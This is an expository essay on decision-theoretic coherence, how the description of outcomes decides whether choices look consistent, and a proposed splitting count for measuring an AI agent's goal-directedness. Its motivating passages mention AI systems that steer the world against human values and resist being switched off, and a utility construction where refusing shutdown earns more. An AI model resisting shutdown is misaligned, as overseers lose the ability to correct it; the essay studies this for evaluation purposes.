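# Finding the coarsest description of outcomes under which an AI agent's behavior is consistent

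## Why coherence depends on how outcomes are described

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, ought to choose. Much of it concerns coherence, which means that a single ranking of outcomes could account for all of an agent's choices. An outcome is whatever a choice brings about, such as being in San Jose tonight. The theory doesn't specify how finely to describe outcomes, and this matters because the same choices can be incoherent under one description and coherent under another.

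Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveler who pays $50 each for rides from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley back to San Francisco. If outcomes are places, the traveler seems to prefer San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and has spent $150 to end up back at the start. If outcomes are whole trips, the choices are consistent, because the traveler wanted a round trip and bought one.

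### The basic terms

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. Someone who pays to leave San Francisco for San Jose, when staying was free, appears to prefer San Jose. Preferences are transitive if preferring X to Y and Y to Z always means preferring X to Z. The traveler's three rides, from San Francisco to San Jose to Berkeley and back to San Francisco, break transitivity because they form a cycle. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function can fit a cycle. Here it would need u(San Jose) > u(San Francisco), u(Berkeley) > u(San Jose) and u(San Francisco) > u(Berkeley), which together would make San Francisco's number larger than itself.

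Whether a cycle exists depends on what the numbers are assigned to. A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, such as the traveler being in Berkeley and $100 poorer. A trajectory, or history, is a whole sequence of states and actions, such as the traveler leaving San Francisco, passing through the other two cities and coming home. Many descriptions lie between these. Formally, a description is a partition, which sorts the most finely described outcomes into blocks so that each outcome is in exactly one block. Outcomes in the same block count as the same. For example, sorting trips by the city where they end gives three blocks. One description is coarser than another if you can get it by merging the other's blocks, so sorting trips by whether they end in San Francisco is coarser than sorting them by final city.

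Researchers often model choices over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, usually with a reward for each step. Classical planning methods, by contrast, assume that an agent knows exactly what each action will bring about, according to a textbook from the University of Queensland. In an MDP, a taxi ride might have a 90% chance of reaching San Jose and a 10% chance of ending in a breakdown. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state ("in San Francisco, take a taxi to San Jose"). Lecture slides from the University of Washington define an optimal policy as one that maximizes expected utility.

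The Markov assumption is that the future depends on the present state and not on the route to it. *MDPs and the Bellman equation intuitively explained* illustrates it with a taxi driver in the same three cities. Once the driver is in San Francisco, the profit on later trips doesn't depend on whether the driver came from Berkeley or San Jose. The assumption is about how the world changes, so a passenger may still care about the route.

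The last term is goal-directedness, which Katja Grace (2021) describes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". For example, a driver who takes back roads to San Jose when the highway floods is goal-directed about reaching San Jose.

### Must capable agents look coherent?

The choice of description matters because people draw conclusions from coherence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that people should expect sufficiently optimized agents to look coherent. He made the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The circle of taxi rides comes from that entry and is a variant of an example by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent with circular preferences spends $150 and ends where it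 began. If it also wants money, or something money can buy, staying at home would have left it better off in one respect and worse off in none. Decision theorists call the circular trip a dominated strategy.

Programmers who see the taxi bills will then want to fix the agent, training will favor versions that waste less, and the agent itself may notice the loss and change. Nobody needs to know decision theory for this to happen, because the $150 loss is enough of a signal. After this optimization, the agent should have no large incoherence that a human could predict in advance, because anything simple enough for a human to spot is also easy enough for the agent to remove.

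Yudkowsky qualifies this by saying that perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has, and that incoherences may remain if they don't make the agent worse off. Someone might also build a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on a lot of hardware and then prevent it from modifying itself, in which case the pressure would never affect it.

The standard mathematical support for arguments of this kind is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. An agent's preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy transitivity and three other axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Independence requires that mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not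 change which one the agent prefers. Continuity requires, roughly, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts the theorem and denies that it constrains what anyone will see a machine do. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

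The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so it maximizes U. For the traveler, the full circle earns 3 points over three steps, and any plan that departs from it earns at most 2. Summing points this way can favor the wrong policy when an action can end the run. If the policy switches the agent off at some step, an agent that refuses loses one point but may keep running and earn many more. Awarding 0 at every step from the first departure onward removes this advantage.

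The construction works for any policy, even a senseless one. Shah applies it to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose action after each history was chosen at random in advance. All three maximize expected utility and cannot be exploited, but few people would say any of them has a goal. A deterministic world has no lotteries for most of the axioms to restrict, so only transitivity remains. Any behavior satisfies transitivity over whole histories, because an observer can always rank the history that happened above the ones that did not.

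Shah rejects only the inference from "this agent is intelligent" to "this agent has goals", and leaves open the possibility that people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons. Shah also grants that the theorem has more content when outcomes are states. But utility functions over states cannot express everything people care about, and no theorem implies that an AI system must have one.

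### States or trajectories

Ngo asks what coherence could mean for observed behavior. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's hypothetical choices at a single moment, but Yudkowsky's argument requires coherence to be a property of real choices made over time. The definition can be extended to such choices in two ways.

Under the state definition, behavior is coherent if some fixed utility u(s) for each state makes every choice the best one available. The value of a state is its own utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

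V(s) = u(s) + max over actions a of E[V(next state) | s, a].

A traveler who circles forever fails this test. An agent that reaches the city with the highest utility does best to stay there, so circling could fit only if all the cities had equal utility. But then the traveler would have no reason to pay for a taxi. *A simple toy coherence theorem*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, proves a similar result for values over a final state. Under the trajectory definition, the outcomes are complete histories of the world, and the traveler passes easily.

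The state definition classifies the taxi rides as incoherent, but it also rules out aims that nobody would call confused. Ngo's example is an author who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. A single snapshot of the world may not show whether the author succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. In correspondence, Shah gave the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety, and who would not be satisfied to play the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Moral rules about how to act often have this form too. The trajectory definition allows all these aims, but Shah's construction shows that it also allows every other pattern of behavior.

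Even if we again describe outcomes as states, the traveler's behavior may still be consistent. Someone who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking they are in a new state and have not completed a cycle. People often ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call that inconsistent, although accepting leads to a state that contains both an ice cream and the memory of having refused one. No coherence axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

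Ngo concludes that the claim about optimized agents has content only if outcomes are sorted by the features humans consider important. The theorems don't supply such a sorting, so Ngo would rather give up formal coherence as a predictor of behavior and speak of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument. The returning traveler's sunburn is a problem for any definition in terms of states. Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, instead suggested grouping together trajectories that no optimization process is likely to tell apart. This keeps the formal notion of coherence, but its content then depends on the grouping.

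### Pressure without proof

Grace defends a weaker form of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, but coherence can make some behaviors more probable than others without ruling any out. Grace also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. An assistant program might buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accept $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. An observer can always invent a preference that explains these choices. But if the assistant really wants its user to have a good membership and to keep money, and it weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, then it has a reason to change, and its builders have a reason to change it.

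Grace expects such repairs to produce a less conflicted version of the same agent. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will also push harder toward whatever it wants, because it no longer works against itself. Grace adds that a creature that values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent, so it is under no internal pressure to change. Whether a creature is under this pressure therefore depends on whether "a red ball" and "a red ball on Tuesday" are one outcome or two for that creature.

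Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace points out that humans still violate the axioms in well-known experiments after hundreds of thousands of years, and AI Impacts' summary of the dispute, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. The pressure also acts on preferences inside the agent, which an outside observer has to infer. Grace tentatively suggests identifying a preference by a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but an observer has to decide what the outcomes are before looking for that tendency.

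Writers on AI had used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and the arguments that do mention them tend to assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If the agent were indifferent between the two, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. Such an agent can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

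One critic replied that by this standard voting theory has no impossibility theorems either, since those also rest on assumptions. Thornley's claim holds on the definition given, but it weakens the case for expected utility more than the case for the simpler requirement that choices contain no cycle, because a test for cycles does not require completeness. Still, an agent with incomplete preferences can choose in a cycle without ever going against a preference. The agent above, for example, might take the album over the egg with a dollar, the plain egg over the album, and the egg with a dollar over the plain egg.

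### Coarseness as a measurement

If coherence is always relative to a description, an observer can ask how coarse the description can get before the agent's choices contradict one another, instead of asking whether the agent is coherent. The proposal is to treat that degree of coarseness as a measure of goal-directedness. The reasoning is that an agent with a goal treats many detailed histories as equivalent, because they all reach the goal or all miss it. A robot that twitches at random looks purposeful only if the observer distinguishes histories by each individual twitch. The coarsest description, which puts every outcome in one block, must be excluded because it erases the difference between what the agent chose and what it rejected.

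Suppose the observer records the traveler's city and number of completed laps, and the traveler can ride on or stay at each step. One lap produces four outcomes: San Francisco at the start, San Jose, Berkeley, and San Francisco after the lap. The traveler chose each outcome after the first over the one before it. Merging any two outcomes either creates a cycle or puts a chosen option in the same block as the option it was chosen over, so the description needs all four blocks. It needs seven blocks for two laps and 3n + 1 for n laps. For a commuter who heads to San Jose from anywhere and stays there, the description needs only two blocks, "San Jose" and "elsewhere", however long the observer watches.

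The result depends on which distinctions the observer may record. If the observer can also distinguish riding from staying, two blocks are enough for the circling traveler as well, who then seems to have the simple aim of being on the move. Two blocks are also enough for Shah's letter-"A" agent, with one for options that begin with the letter and one for the rest. A low number of blocks is therefore evidence of a goal only if the observer decided beforehand which distinctions are allowed.

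Such a number would be useful for evaluating AI agents. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* (2024) starts from a worry about AI systems that reliably steer the world toward some configuration, against human values and even when people try to switch them off. A system could do this without any clear internal representation of an objective, so an evaluator who searches its internals for a goal might find nothing and still have reason to worry. The evaluator can examine the system's behavior instead, but a yes-or-no test of coherence is useless because every agent passes under a fine enough description. A degree of coarseness would let the evaluator compare two models on the same tasks, or follow one model through its training. It would also make Grace's hypothesis testable. If coherence pressure pushes agents toward goals, versions of a model from late in training should remain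 consistent under coarser descriptions than early versions do.

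## Stating the index exactly

Comparing agents requires an exact definition of the index. Taken literally, "the coarsest description under which behavior is consistent" is the same description for every agent, so it can't be used to compare them. Two revised definitions do work, and both start from a list of outcomes that the observer fixes in advance. The merging count is the number of distinctions in the list that the observer must erase to make the agent's choices consistent, and the splitting count is the number the observer must add.

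No published paper seems to define and test this exact index, though *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measure goal-directedness in other ways. The definitions below build on standard ones from economics, and any result without a source is derived from these definitions.

### Menus and arrows

The data are a list of observations, each recording a menu of options open to the agent and the option it chose. Economists call a rule that assigns a choice to every menu a choice function. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) assumes that the observer knows the choice from every possible menu, which for ten options means 1,023 menus. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) allows any collection of menus, and the index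 can also be computed from any collection.

Maurice, a character in the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), faces three menus with two options each. He chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home.

To test behavior under a description, draw a point for each block. Then, for every observation, draw an arrow from the block of the chosen option to the block of each rejected option, leaving out any arrow that would start and end in the same block. This is the revealed-preference graph between blocks. The behavior is consistent under the description if no path of arrows leads back to where it started. If Maurice's three options have a block each, the graph is

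home → Rome → mountaineering → home,

and the behavior is inconsistent.

Checking for cycles is the right test because a utility function can fit the agent's choices exactly when the graph has none. In a finite graph without cycles, at least one block has no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise you could follow arrows backward until you returned to a block you had already visited, which would make a cycle. You can rank that block first, remove it from the graph, and repeat until no blocks remain. If you then give the blocks decreasing numbers in that order, the agent always chose the option with the highest number on the menu. If the graph has a cycle, no numbers can work, for the same reason that none could fit the taxi traveler's rides.

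Economists call this condition the congruence axiom. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain it, if a chain of choices reveals one option to be at least as good as another, no choice from any menu may reveal the other to be better. When the agent picks exactly one option from each menu, the axiom amounts to having no cycles in the revealed preferences. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a 1966 proof by Marcel Richter that the axiom holds exactly when a single ranking explains all the choices.

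When an agent chooses over time, the observer has to know which options were really available before drawing the arrows. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) considers Alice, who makes one choice this week and another next week, and whose preferences may change in between. Suppose that this week Alice would like to save for a trip but foresees that next week she will spend the money on restaurants. The trip is then not a real option for her, so the graph should not have an arrow from what she chose to the trip. If she does not foresee the change, she chooses as though the trip were available, and the graph should include that arrow. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find that the right test in both cases is a no-cycle condition, applied to a different set of arrows in each.

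Indifference causes another problem. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally might choose tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, and the graph then has an arrow in each direction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by letting an agent select several options from a menu as equally good. But a record of behavior usually shows only the one option the agent took, so an indifferent agent can look inconsistent.

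### Why "the coarsest consistent description" is trivial

If a description puts every outcome in one block, the graph has a single point and no arrows, so it has no cycles, whatever the agent did. Maurice's three options all become "a way to spend a holiday", which removes the contradiction. No description can be coarser, so the coarsest consistent description is the same for every agent. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about state abstractions, which are groupings of the states in an MDP. The coarsest one maps all states to a single abstract state.

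The one-block description also makes the test behave strangely as an observer moves from fine descriptions to coarse ones. Suppose that Maurice distinguishes staying home when the alternative was Rome (Hr) from staying home when the alternative was mountaineering (Hm), because turning down the mountains looks cowardly and turning down Rome does not. With R for Rome and M for mountaineering, the graph is

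Hr → R → M → Hm,

which has no cycle. Merge Hr and Hm into "home", and the cycle returns. Merge everything, and it disappears again. So the fine description passes, the middle one fails and the coarse one passes. An observer who merged blocks one pair at a time and stopped at the first failure would never find out that the coarsest description passes. But it passes only because it no longer records what Maurice chose.

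A natural repair is to require a description to be choice-preserving, so that it never puts a chosen option and a rejected option from the same menu into one block. This rules out the single block as soon as the agent rejects anything. It also makes the test monotone, meaning that if a choice-preserving description passes, every finer description passes too. Suppose some finer description had a cycle. Merging its blocks to form the coarser description would preserve every arrow in the cycle, because a choice-preserving description never puts both ends of an arrow in one block. The coarser graph would then contain a closed loop, so the coarser description would have failed.

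With this repair, the index could be the smallest number of blocks in any consistent, choice-preserving description. By this count, the taxi traveler needed four blocks for one lap and the commuter needed two. But this number can also be made trivial.

Tag every option with the menu it appeared on, so that "home, from the menu of home and Rome" and "home, from the menu of mountaineering and home" are different outcomes. Maurice's three menus contain six tagged options. Now sort them into two blocks:

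| What Maurice took | What Maurice left |
|---|---|
| home (when Rome was the alternative) | Rome (when home was the alternative) |
| Rome (when mountaineering was the alternative) | mountaineering (when Rome was the alternative) |
| mountaineering (when home was the alternative) | home (when mountaineering was the alternative) |

Every arrow goes from the left column to the right one, so there is no cycle, and no chosen option shares a block with an option rejected from the same menu. An agent that rejects anything needs at least two blocks. The argument doesn't depend on what Maurice chose, so the answer is two for every such agent.

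Tagging options with the menu is sometimes not enough. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a consumer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in warm weather and soup over salad in cold weather. The menu is the same but the choices differ, so the observer has to tag the options with the occasion as well. "What it took" and "what it left" then apply as before.

This is Shah's construction in another form. One block contains the outcomes the agent took, which Shah gave utility 1, and the other contains the outcomes it left, which Shah gave utility 0.

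Philosophers who defend the axioms of decision theory have long used finer descriptions to explain away apparent violations. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the middle slice of cake when there are three and the smaller slice when there are two. If each option includes what the guest leaves for other people, the two menus have no options in common, so a rule about how choices from different menus must fit together holds vacuously. Baccelli and Mongin add that defenders of this strategy seem never to have considered coarser descriptions. The two-block description shows that coarsening also makes such a rule hold vacuously once the options carry tags.

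Refusing all tags doesn't help either, because the index would then be undefined for Maurice. Every pair of his three options appears together on some menu, so a choice-preserving description cannot merge any of them, and without merging, his choices form a cycle. No description in terms of home, Rome and mountaineering is therefore both consistent and choice-preserving.

The smallest number of blocks is the wrong measure of goal-directedness, even where it exists and no one has added tags. If behavior is consistent when every outcome has its own block, this number equals the number of outcomes on the longest path of arrows. Two outcomes on one path can't share a block, because that would either create a cycle or join a chosen option to a rejected one. Grouping outcomes by the length of the longest path that starts from them uses exactly that many blocks. Suppose a person ranks ten fruits,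 always eats the best one available, and has taken each fruit over the next one down. They need ten blocks, while Shah's agent that always chooses the option beginning with "A" needs two. The fruit eater would therefore seem much less goal-directed than the letter-"A" agent just for having a detailed ranking, although neither ever contradicts itself.

### The merging count

A better index counts contradictions relative to a list of n outcomes, or labels, that the observer fixes before looking at the choices. For Maurice the labels are home, Rome and mountaineering, so n = 3.

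The observer erases distinctions between these n labels by merging them into blocks, using as few mergers as possible, until no cycles remain. If s blocks are left, the merging count is n − s. A single block containing every label is still consistent, but it takes n − 1 mergers, the maximum, so the observer accepts it only if no finer grouping works.

There is always exactly one finest consistent merger. Suppose that paths of arrows lead from outcome x to outcome y and back. If x and y are in different blocks, the round trip leaves x's block and returns to it, which creates a cycle between blocks, so the observer has to merge x and y. Once the observer has merged all such pairs and nothing else, no cycle remains, because a cycle between blocks would mean that paths lead both ways between outcomes that were not merged.

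For Maurice, arrows lead both ways between every two options, so the only consistent merger puts every option in a single block, and the merging count is 2. If the observer merges only home and Rome, for example, into "sleeping in a bed", then Maurice has chosen a bed over the mountains and also the mountains over a bed.

The merging count is meant to omit the choice-preserving condition. For the person who drinks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, one merger combines tea and coffee into "a hot drink". This puts a chosen drink and a rejected one together, but it is a better description than the original if the person is indifferent between them. If they have a reason to drink coffee on Tuesdays, though, the merger hides that reason.

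One mistake can raise the merging count to its maximum. Suppose someone compares ten cities two at a time and follows a fixed ranking in 44 of the 45 comparisons, but chooses the tenth city over the first. Arrows then lead from the first city down through all the others to the tenth and back to the first, so all ten cities end up in one block and the merging count is 9, the worst possible score.

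### The splitting count

For the splitting count, the observer instead starts with the n labels and makes distinctions within them. At first, the block for "home" contains home on every occasion when it was available. A split divides one block into two, so that home on some occasions becomes a different outcome from home on the others. The splitting count, k, is the smallest number of splits that removes every cycle. Splitting never merges labels, so if the original list separates each chosen option from the options rejected with it, every resulting description is choice-preserving.

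To compare agents on a scale from 0 to 1, define

score = 1 − k/(n − 1).

An agent that needs no splits scores 1. The formula needs at least two labels.

With no splits, Maurice's graph has a cycle, so k is at least 1. One split removes the cycle by dividing home into Hr, which Maurice chose over Rome, and Hm, which Maurice turned down for mountaineering. The graph becomes the chain from earlier, Hr → R → M → Hm, which fits the utility function u(Hr) = 4, u(R) = 3, u(M) = 2 and u(Hm) = 1. With n = 3 and k = 1, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

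The observer could have divided one of the other labels instead. Write Rh for Rome when the alternative was home, Rm for Rome when the alternative was mountaineering, and Mh and Mr in the same way. The three possible orders are:

| Label divided | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Home | Hr, R, M, Hm |
| Rome | Rm, M, H, Rh |
| Mountaineering | Mh, H, R, Mr |

All three need one split and give a score of 0.5. Maurice's remark about cowardice favors splitting home, but his choices alone do not, so choices can determine the score without determining the description.

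The definition counts blocks instead of referring to "the coarsest" description because there may not be one. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a maximally coarse abstraction, which has no coarser alternative among those under consideration, from the coarsest one, which is coarser than all the others. Maurice has three maximally coarse descriptions that keep the original labels apart, but no coarsest one. Some models of choice do have a unique coarsest partition. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) proves this for agents who choose at random in two stages, first a category and then an option within it. Every other partition that fits the same choice probabilities subdivides the coarsest one.

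Maximally coarse descriptions can also differ in size. Suppose an agent has chosen home over Rome and Rome over home, and has chosen both ways between home and mountaineering. Splitting home once removes both cycles and gives four blocks. Splitting Rome and mountaineering once each also removes both cycles but gives five blocks. This second description is still maximally coarse, because undoing either split would bring back a cycle. The splitting count uses the smaller description, so k = 1.

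### Why the score runs from 0 to 1

The divisor is n − 1 because n − 1 splits are always enough. The observer can leave any one label whole and split each of the others into the occasions when the agent took it and the occasions when the agent rejected it. If the "taken" blocks go at the top, the undivided label in the middle and the "rejected" blocks at the bottom, every arrow points downward. The observer needs all n − 1 splits if the agent has at some time chosen each label over every other label. Any two undivided labels would then form a cycle, so the observer can leave only one label whole, and the score is 0.

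Like the two-block description, the bound relies on sorting options into those the agent took and those it left. The splitting count allows this, but k increases by 1 for each label the observer divides this way. Broome worried that transitivity becomes an empty requirement if anyone may redescribe outcomes at will. Counting the splits restores some content, because it distinguishes behavior that becomes consistent after one split from behavior that needs twenty.

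By the same reasoning, k equals the smallest number of labels whose removal would leave a graph without cycles. Any successful set of splits must divide at least one label on every cycle, because otherwise a cycle of undivided labels would remain. Conversely, if a set of labels includes at least one from every cycle, dividing each of them once is enough. Their "taken" parts can go at the top, their "left" parts at the bottom, and the undivided labels in between, in an order that fits the remaining arrows. Mathematicians call the smallest such set a minimum feedback vertex set, and finding one is hard in general.

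*Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) uses this quantity to count the observations that an economist must discard before the rest fit a single ranking. Each point of its graph is an observation of what a consumer bought, and the smallest set gives the count. For the splitting count, the observer keeps all the observations and changes the description of the outcomes. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) also splits points of a revealed-preference graph. Its graph represents observed play in two-player games, and some pairs of moves get one point for the row player and another for the column player.

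Bhattacharyya and colleagues come close to the splitting count. They pair each option with its menu and ask which pairs are distinguishable. The option "home" is the same outcome on two menus unless the agent's criteria distinguish the two pairs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use those criteria to sort the pairs into outcomes, and do not look for the sorting with the fewest outcomes. For choices that vary only with the menu, k is the smallest number of extra outcomes that such a sorting must create.

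The range from 0 to 1 also depends on letting the observer split a label by any feature of the occasion. If the observer may use only some features, k can exceed n − 1. Suppose the taxi traveler's labels are the three cities, and the observer may split them only by the number of completed laps. Two laps then require seven blocks, so k = 4 and the formula gives −1. In such cases it is better to report k itself. If the observer may also distinguish arriving in a city from staying there, one split of San Francisco is enough for any number of laps, and the traveler scores 0.5, the same as Maurice.

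### The two counts side by side

The table gives both counts for several agents, assuming that the observer may split by any feature of the occasion. The restaurant customer comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, as Kalai and colleagues retell the example. The customer picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs, perhaps because a kitchen that serves frog's legs is likely to cook steak well. The cake eater faces every possible selection from eight slices of different sizes and always takes the second-largest slice on offer.

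| Agent | Labels (n) | Merging count | Splitting count (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter who always heads for San Jose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maurice | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restaurant customer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eater of salad in the heat and soup in the cold | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who ranks ten cities and slips once | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Cake eater | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.14 |

The splitting count is never larger than the merging count, because wherever merging puts several labels into one block, splitting all but one of them would also remove the cycles among them. The gap is widest for the person with ten cities. One split isolates the slip, for instance by treating the tenth city as a different outcome on that one occasion, while merging erases the whole ranking. If the data contain occasional errors, the splitting count is more sensible.

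One weakness of the normalized score is that it depends on the number of labels. The person who eats salad in the heat and soup in the cold is behaving sensibly but scores 0, because with two labels a single split is already the maximum. Adding labels that are never part of a cycle raises the score. If Maurice also turns down a trip to Oslo whenever someone suggests one, n rises to 4 while k stays at 1, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although he is as inconsistent about the other three options as before. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that face the same labels and the same menus.

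The published measure closest to the splitting count comes from Kalai and colleagues, who explain a set of choices with several rankings instead of one. Each choice must be the best option on its menu according to at least one of the rankings, and their measure is the smallest number of rankings that meets this condition. Maurice's choices require two rankings. Home over Rome over mountaineering explains the first two choices, and mountaineering over home over Rome explains the third. Kalai and colleagues prove that choices among N options never require more than N − 1 rankings, and that the share of choice functions requiring fewer shrinks to zero as N grows.

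The two measures can differ widely. Kalai and colleagues show that always taking the second-best of N options requires log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is three for the cake eater's eight slices. The splitting count is 6, only one short of the maximum. The largest slice needs no split, because the cake eater never takes it when there is a choice. Among the other seven, each slice beats every other on some menu and loses to it on another, so the observer must split all but one. The counts differ so much because a new ranking can reorder all the slices at once, while a split changes only one label.

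Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, in part because counting rankings does not measure how simple the rule is for when each one applies. Two rankings explain the restaurant customer well partly because that rule is simple. One applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they are not. The splitting count has the same limitation. "Home when the alternative was Rome" and "home on the third, seventeenth and forty-second occasions" both count as one split, although only the first sounds like something a person could care about.

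They also say that an observer who learns what the agent cares about should include it in the description of the options. For example, the cake eater may be trying not to look greedy. If the options are labelled "the second-largest slice" and "any other slice", instead of as eight individual slices, the same choices contain no cycle, and the score rises from 0.14 to 1.

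## Deciding which distinctions may count

Relabeling the slices raised the cake eater's score without changing any choices. The splitting count includes only the distinctions the observer adds to the starting list, so an observer who puts enough distinctions on that list at the start can give any agent a perfect score. The index is informative only if the observer rules out some distinctions before looking at the choices. A description is admissible if it uses only distinctions the observer allowed in advance.

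Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe two extremes. Staying home can count as the same outcome on every menu, in which case the ordinary test for cycles applies, or as a different outcome on each menu, in which case a violation becomes a "logical impossibility". Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have suggested several intermediate rules for which distinctions count, mostly for purposes other than measuring goal-directedness.

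### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's worry that transitivity could become an empty requirement belongs to a longer argument against moderate Humeanism, a view named after the philosopher David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality forbids only inconsistent combinations. The argument, which Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, goes roughly like this:

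1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Some people, like Maurice with his fear of looking cowardly, have cyclic preferences that seem reasonable.
3. Transitivity survives such cases if staying home is two outcomes, one cowardly and one not.
4. The same move works on every cycle, because anyone can divide an option by what the alternative was.
5. So if people may divide outcomes however they like, transitivity rules nothing out.
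6. To rule something out, a theory must either deny that some of these outcomes are different or require people to be indifferent between them.
7. Either way, the theory implies that certain preferences are irrational by themselves, which moderate Humeans deny.

Broome concludes that moderate Humeanism fails, and accepts the restriction in step 6. Two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a justifier and ties it to how good the outcomes are. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, that makes staying home worse, so Maurice may count the two ways of staying home as different outcomes.

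The rule is meant to exclude people like Herb, Filipović's fictional investor. Herb cares only about returns, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else is on offer, so the rule treats them as one outcome and Herb's preferences remain cyclic.

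Other feelings are harder to classify. Suppose Maurice objects to staying home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly after turning down real ones. To decide whether silliness is a justifier, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying home. But Filipović points out that we can't settle this without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two evenings as different. And if silliness is a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't.

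Broome's rule has another drawback for measurement, because the index should detect goals whether or not they are sensible. A collector might drive all day for a stamp with a certain misprint but refuse to leave the house for an ordinary copy. If the observer decides nobody has a reason to prefer the misprint, both stamps get the same label. The collector then seems to choose the stamp over a day at home and a day at home over the stamp. An evaluator who used this rule on AI systems would give low scores to systems with strange goals, which may be the ones that most need attention.

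### Leaving the description to someone else

The philosopher Hadrien Mamou replied to Broome that decision theory presupposes a description and does not evaluate it. On this view, as Filipović explains it, the theory applies only once the description contains every detail that matters to the agent, and a separate theory is needed to determine whether it does. This separation is useful in practice because if the same theory were used to choose the description and evaluate the preferences, nobody could tell whether a violation came from a bad description or from bad choices.

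But someone still has to choose the description, and the agent's own sense of what matters is a poor guide. Herb cares a great deal whether Fiat appears next to Volkswagen or Renault, so he would list Fiat as two outcomes and pass the test. James Dreier, another philosopher, proposed also asking about choices that nobody could face, such as whether Maurice would choose staying home without cowardice over mountaineering. Filipović notes that Herb's answers to these questions could fit his ranking too. A further problem for the index is that a record of behavior doesn't contain the answers.

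Filipović argues that every rule for dividing outcomes more finely will fail in one of two ways. If the agent's interests determine which outcomes are different, then the same interests both sort the outcomes and rank them. Anyone who ranks an outcome A in two places has some reason for doing so, and that reason also divides A into two outcomes, so hardly any preferences count as inconsistent. If something else determines which outcomes are different, we need a theory of which reasons are good, and what counts as a good reason will depend on the setting. For instance, whether refusing a mountain trip is cowardly depends partly on the culture.

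Filipović therefore suggests keeping outcomes coarse. An outcome should be something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of the alternatives. Its description can still include some facts about the past. A stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100 whatever else was available, but staying home is the same outcome whichever trip Maurice turned down.

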